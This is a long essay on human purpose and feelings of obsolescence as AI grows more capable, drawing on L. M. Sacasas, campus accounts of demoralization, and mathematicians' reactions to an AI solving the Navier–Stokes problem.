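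Elon Musk compares people to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for a greater digital intelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. By October 2026 he was presenting that role as a possible success for humanity, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports.

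In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, Musk again suggested that people may be only a boot program. He expected machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over. He still said he was on the human side, according to the Chinese edition in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He also recalled that Larry Page, a founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humanity's future.

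Musk's comparison fits the idea of people as outdated computers better than Altman's or Sutskever's. But he can expect machines to surpass people and still think that people matter just as much, as his quarrel with Page suggests he does.

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in 1987. He expected people to discard their bodies and machines to take over as our descendants, "in whom we can take pride" (quoted in Wright, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, 2026). Anders's listeners had told him that pride was the proper response to our machines. Moravec's pride was like a parent's, and he was content for the machines to replace us.

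### Is the mind a computer?

A defender of Sutskever would say that he was stating a scientific hypothesis, not insulting anyone. According to the computational theory of mind, a physical system thinks by forming representations and transforming them according to rules. When a shopper works out her change, some states of her brain represent the price and the money she handed over, and orderly changes in those states produce the answer. The theory doesn't imply that a brain resembles a laptop or that a laptop is better than a brain.

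A critic could say that Sacasas has mistaken the theory's origin for a reason to doubt it. The theory may have begun as a metaphor, but so may the idea that the heart is a pump. People now accept that the heart literally is a pump, and they don't feel diminished by it.

Footnotes2Plato's *Human Consciousness in a Cybernetic Age* (2026) complains, much as Sacasas does, that the metaphor "cognition is computation" has become almost common sense. It appears in both neuroscience journals and AI advertisements. But people may have come to accept it because it is true.

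Sacasas could accept the hypothesis and still object to how people use it. A doctor who judged her patients' worth by how many litres their hearts pumped would have misunderstood the discovery that the heart is a pump. Even if remembering is a kind of computation, a brother can let his sister down in doing it, and a theory that leaves this out has not yet explained remembering. Altman's calculation also depends on treating people as devices for answering questions, and no finding about the brain could show that this is their purpose.

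Sacasas could also deny that the same mind would exist in a different material. Black Roberts emphasised the old philosophical argument that the intellect is immaterial, while Sacasas puts more weight on the body. In his essay on LaMDA, he rejects the idea of a soul that could live equally well in flesh or in lines of code. Sutskever's argument depends on nearly the opposite claim, that a digital machine can do whatever a biological one does. The two men disagree about what minds are, and Sacasas can't win that argument by pointing out that Sutskever is using a metaphor.

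Sacasas offers an explanation of why the picture of people as computers appeals to those who have never read cognitive science. In The Convivial Society's *Render Unto the Machine*, he describes spending a couple of hours with a credit card company's customer service. He dealt first with an automated system, then with several people who spoke much as it did, and finally with someone who took responsibility for his problem. He says the earlier staff were not to blame, because the company's system required them to behave that way. He argues that modern institutions have been "schooling people toward their own future obsolescence" by making work so mechanical that a machine can take it over.

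If so, the comparison between people and machines seems accurate partly because employers have made it so. This explains the metaphor's appeal well, but it doesn't bear on whether the theory is true, since the employee who finally helped him may have been computing too.

### Predicting words

In the same Plough interview, Sacasas called language models "extremely powerful and elaborate prediction machines." He said they predict which word is likely to come next without anything like an understanding of the question. Many people held this view at the time. Hall's *The Gospel according to LaMDA* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who described LaMDA as "a spreadsheet for words." Others already doubted this view. In July 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, that paid particular attention to whether language models understand what they are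 saying.

Later research has made the "only prediction" view harder to defend. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models wrote a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model had already represented the word "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model still produced one word at a time, but it had planned how the line would end. The phrase "predicting the next word" describes what a model outputs and much of what its makers train it to do, but it explains little about how the model arrives at the word.

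Whether this kind of planning counts as understanding depends on how understanding is defined. Sacasas told Plough that a fuller notion of intelligence would include self-awareness and bodily experience, and the couplet isn't evidence of either. He has also qualified his account since 2023. In *Re-sourcing the Mind*, he repeated that models predict words, but he mentioned "other critical inputs" and said it would be disingenuous to shrug off the achievement. In June 2026, he still denied in The Convivial Society that AI is conscious.

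The newer findings weaken one part of his case. If a model does plan, then "planning" may describe it literally, and someone who uses the word has not necessarily forgotten a metaphor. His point about memory still holds because it concerns what remembering is for people, and the man who forgot his sister would owe her an apology no matter how much a language model understood.

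## If machines outperform people, is there reason to feel obsolete?

In *Do Not Resign From Life*, published in The Convivial Society on 2 June 2026, Sacasas grants for the sake of argument that language models can think, reason and use language. He then asks why that should stop him from thinking for himself.

Sacasas wrote the essay in response to what he calls demoralization, a loss of purpose and confidence. His working thesis is that "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization", at least as companies now deploy it, though he allows for exceptions. He argues that people become demoralized when they hand over activities that used to give them satisfaction and a sense of accomplishment. Even those who hand over nothing may come to doubt their skills because the machines are all around them. In *Out of the Wilderness*, an earlier issue of his newsletter The Convivial Society, he wrote that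 a burnout society had turned into a demoralized one. A burnt-out person needs rest, but a demoralized person doubts that the work is worth going back to.

### Sadness on campus

Sacasas calls his evidence anecdotal, and most of it comes from universities. Clay Shirky, an administrator at New York University, spent two years talking with professors and students about AI. In *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?* (2025), he reported that professors had been vexed, curious, angry or excited, but towards the end of 2024 many began to say they were sad. They had followed the university's advice on steering students away from harmful uses, but the advice wasn't working. One had reworded his assignments so that AI would fail at them, and his students complained that he was interfering with their "learning styles."

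Some students were unhappy too. One said AI "has taken creativity away from me." Another, apparently in their final year, wrote on Reddit that they could not go ten seconds without ChatGPT, had lost all motivation and would graduate having retained nothing.

Shirky has spoken with hundreds of people, according to Washington Square News (2025), but he was not running a survey, and he doesn't say in his essay what share of them were sad. The professors he quotes were upset that their teaching had stopped working, and the students were upset that they had become dependent. None of them says that a machine is better than they are. Their complaint is closer to Illich's worry about dependence than to the shame of Anders's companion T.

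The same is true of Jane Sloan Peters, a historical theologian who got choked up in front of her class. She says in Daily Nous' *Grieving What AI Has Taken from Learning* that she grieves because her students no longer struggle towards ideas of their own.

For the second cause, Sacasas cites Marc Watkins, a university teacher who writes that "the true crisis here is purpose." In *What Happens When Students Stop Believing Their Work Matters*, Watkins describes a student he calls Drew, who sat in the front row, contributed to every discussion and never handed in any assignments, not even the ones that invited him to use AI. Watkins suspects that Drew had stopped seeing the point of work a machine could do.

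Watkins says he never found out why Drew handed in nothing. He says students failing to hand in work is not exactly new, that it got worse after the pandemic, and that screen time may play a part. Drew is also a weak example of someone who doubts his own abilities, since he shared his ideas freely in every class. He may have thought that talking to people still mattered and writing papers did not, which would fit Watkins's suspicion. But he may equally have been ill or frightened of a blank page.

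So far, experiments have produced more evidence about learning than about morale. Shirky cites a 2024 study in which students did better while they had access to GPT-4 but, once they lost it, did worse than students who had never had it. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* describes an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT engaged a narrower range of brain networks and struggled to quote what they had just written. These results support the claim that people lose something when they hand over their work, but they don't show that anyone felt less worthwhile as a result.

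Sacasas's second cause would be hard to test. If AI demoralizes people merely by existing, it also affects people who never use it, so comparing users with non-users would miss the effect. Comparing students before and after 2022 would confuse the effects of AI with the aftermath of the pandemic. Researchers might do better to follow people in a profession where AI improved suddenly and compare them with people in a profession where it did not.

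### The kite

Sacasas tells people who have lost heart that if they are meant to do something, it makes no difference that a machine can do it as well or better: "It is still your thing to do." He thinks people go wrong by asking what makes humans special as a species. Anyone who bases her dignity on the fact that only humans can reason loses that basis as soon as something else can.

He compares people to the swallow-tailed kite, a bird of prey. Aircraft fly faster and farther than the kite, but nobody concludes that the kite should stop flying or is a lesser bird. In the same way, he says, people should think, write and use their judgment because doing so makes them happy. He takes his title from the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno, who wrote, "I will not resign from life; I must be dismissed."

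One commenter on the essay in The Convivial Society called it "oddly defeatist" and said that human beings are irreplaceable because of their bodies, taste and experience. Sacasas agrees that the body matters, but his argument is safer without the claim that people are irreplaceable, because it would still hold if someone built a machine with excellent taste.

The argument also shows why it is a mistake to call a person obsolete. Pocket calculators made the slide rule obsolete because its only purpose was to give answers. A person does not exist to give answers, so a machine that gives better ones can make her job obsolete, but not her. T. missed this when he looked at himself from the machines' point of view.

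The kite example is less helpful than it seems, because a kite flies partly to catch insects, and aeroplanes don't feed it. A closer comparison would be a kite that a machine fed every morning. It might still enjoy flying, but it would have lost one of its main reasons to fly. Many people are in that position, because they work partly for pleasure and partly because somebody needs the result.

### Drills

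Sacasas does not think people should do everything themselves. In The Convivial Society two weeks later, he discussed the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 remark that civilization advances as people become able to perform more operations without thinking about them. Sacasas often sees it quoted to support leaving mental work to machines, but he points out that Whitehead was talking about mathematical notation, which a person has to learn before it can save her any thought.

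Sacasas gives the example of an athlete's drills. A girl learning basketball at first has to watch the ball while she dribbles. After thousands of repetitions she can dribble without thinking about it, so she can look up and notice an open teammate. If she had a machine do the drills so that she could go straight to the exciting part of the game, she would still have to look down at the ball and, as Sacasas says, would never get to the exciting part.

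Only practice gives her the ability to dribble. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, the dribbling happens without her thinking about it.

The example doesn't show that every tedious task is a drill. A basketball player loses nothing by letting somebody else make her shoes, and a machine that returned the ball after each shot would give her more practice. She has reason to do a task herself if it builds the ability she wants. Sacasas suspects that some activities have no parts anyone can safely remove, and he asks whether there is a tipping point after which civilization declines as people do more without thinking, but he leaves both questions open.

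The distinction helps answer the objection that many people feel more capable when they use AI. Another reader of *Do Not Resign From Life* compared AI to the "tesseract" in Madeleine L'Engle's novel *A Wrinkle in Time*, which folds space so that a traveller can skip the distance. Someone who can't program can now describe an app in plain English and get working code. If she wanted the app and didn't want to become a programmer, she is right to feel more capable, because for her the programming was like making the shoes. Sacasas accounts for cases like hers only in his general admission that there are exceptions to his thesis.

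For someone trying to learn, the result can be badly misleading. Shirky describes a Tennessee pupil with dyslexia, known in court documents as William A. He dictated his topic to a computer, pasted the words into a program such as ChatGPT, and ran the resulting paper through another program to fix the style. In 2024 he graduated with a B-plus average, but he could not read or even spell his own name. The school district argued that producing the assignments was an acceptable substitute for being able to read, but the courts disagreed and ordered it to give him hundreds of hours of tutoring.

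### Mathematics after September 2026

Mathematics is a good test of Sacasas's argument because machines can now do the part of mathematics that outsiders admire most. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The AI proved that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down at a point called a singularity. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* that the proof came with a version a computer can check line by line. A month later OpenAI released 722 more mathematical write-ups.

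Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. When a person solved such a problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large number of hurried answers will disrupt this process, and they expect other professions to face the same difficulty.

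Part of their case matches Sacasas's point about drills. A supervisor often gives a student a problem so that she develops skills by working on it. If an AI solves it, the supervisor has a solution, but the student has learned very little.

But the medallists may have to give up the position they have chosen. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and then go no further. If it also learns to find the right concepts and explain them clearly, people who staked their worth on understanding will be in the same situation as the problem-solvers are now. Doğan adds that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for how many papers they published, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

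The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that AI has not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because mathematicians must be able to understand and use a real solution. This depends mostly on how one defines "solve". The AI settled the question, though people may not yet understand why the answer is correct. They are more persuasive when they say that even a perfectly clear proof would not finish mathematics, since mathematicians also invent theories, teach, and make things they find beautiful.

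Sacasas can defend the value of understanding without claiming that machines lack it. If an AI understands a theorem, I still don't, just as I am no fitter because somebody else went for a run. The physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026) makes this point satirically in *Why are we even doing all this?*, pretending to be eager for ChatGPT to watch sunsets and eat good meals for him to save time. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) also says that understanding is part of what makes life meaningful, though he considers its usefulness the deeper reason to care about it, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know. But a future AI might work that out for them, while it could not be curious for them.

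Not every mathematician is mainly after understanding. Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he and many of his colleagues are driven by the wish to solve problems. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, getting 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that something similar happens with every power. This got him no closer to proving the theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better because he had played with it himself.

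This seems to be what Sacasas has in mind. The boy spent happy hours on something other people already knew, and their knowing it did him no harm. But he was drawn in by a famous problem that nobody had solved, and he didn't know that Euler had proved the case of cubes two centuries earlier. We can't know whether he would have started if a phone could have shown him the whole proof.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a harder case for Sacasas. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). The kite can fly however many aeroplanes there are, but a mathematician cannot be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved. He could still solve it for himself, as people still climb mountains that others have climbed, but that is a different pleasure.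 Sacasas's argument cannot restore the pleasure of being first, so a mathematician who loses it has reason to be sad, though not ashamed.

### When nobody needs the result

Gowers's group at Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, so Gowers says "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared." He still thinks it is valuable to understand how people find proofs.

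Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind who also responded to the medallists, thinks they should not mourn. He says that finding longitude at sea was once a celebrated scientific problem, and now satellites do it and nobody minds. But most sailors wanted to know where they were and didn't particularly want to calculate it. The example shows that people happily give up a skill they valued only for its results, but many mathematicians also value theirs for other reasons.

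In some work, part of what people need is for a person to do it. Watkins repeats the story of Natalie Lahr, a Barnard College student who went to the writing centre for help. The tutor pasted her essay prompt into an AI tool and gave her the outline it produced. "Why am I even here?" she wondered. The outline may have been excellent, but she had gone for a tutor's attention and did not get it.

This reply works better for tutors than for people whose customers never meet them. Someone who checks invoices may have been proud that the company relied on her to catch mistakes. Once software catches more of them, the company no longer needs her to check, and nobody cared whether a person did it. She probably wouldn't check invoices for pleasure, either. Sacasas's advice only makes sense for her if she finds something else that is hers to do.

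### Lost income

She may also have lost her salary, and a critic could call that the real harm. Anders insisted that Promethean shame is different from fear for one's job, but many people who talk about feeling obsolete may simply be afraid of being poor. Sacasas sets the economic side apart, writing that other people "can turn the machine against us" but calling that a different problem.

Some of the mathematicians are dismayed even though they are famous professors with secure posts and little reason to fear for their salaries, which suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. Most workers are less protected. Suzy Welch, a professor at New York University's business school, describes students who wonder whether "their expensively educated brains are special after all" while nervous employers postpone their start dates. The two worries probably make each other worse, since a delayed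 job can look like proof that one's brain wasn't special.

Forecasts about work differ. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, expects more jobs than there are people to do them. Brad Littlejohn fears that income and power will diverge radically, with a small elite using AI very effectively and everybody else being used by it. If Loh is right, the loss of income would be less serious, but people might not find the new jobs worth doing.

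Sacasas separates money from meaning too sharply. Suppose a translator loves her work and supports two children with it, and then her agency switches to AI. She can still translate poems on Sundays, but she now needs other work during the week to pay the rent. Telling her not to resign does little good, because the agency has already dismissed her. If it had offered to pay her full salary for staying at home, she would have been much better off, though she might still have missed being needed.

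Sacasas admits in a footnote that "invite" is a euphemism for how companies get people to hand over their work, because some people are pressured or even coerced, under threat of falling into a permanent underclass. He mentions a New Yorker writer whose sixth-grade daughter has a school laptop that offers to write for her whenever she starts an essay. She dismisses the offers, but they keep coming back. A child can follow Sacasas's advice and write the essay herself, but the school could also turn the prompts off.
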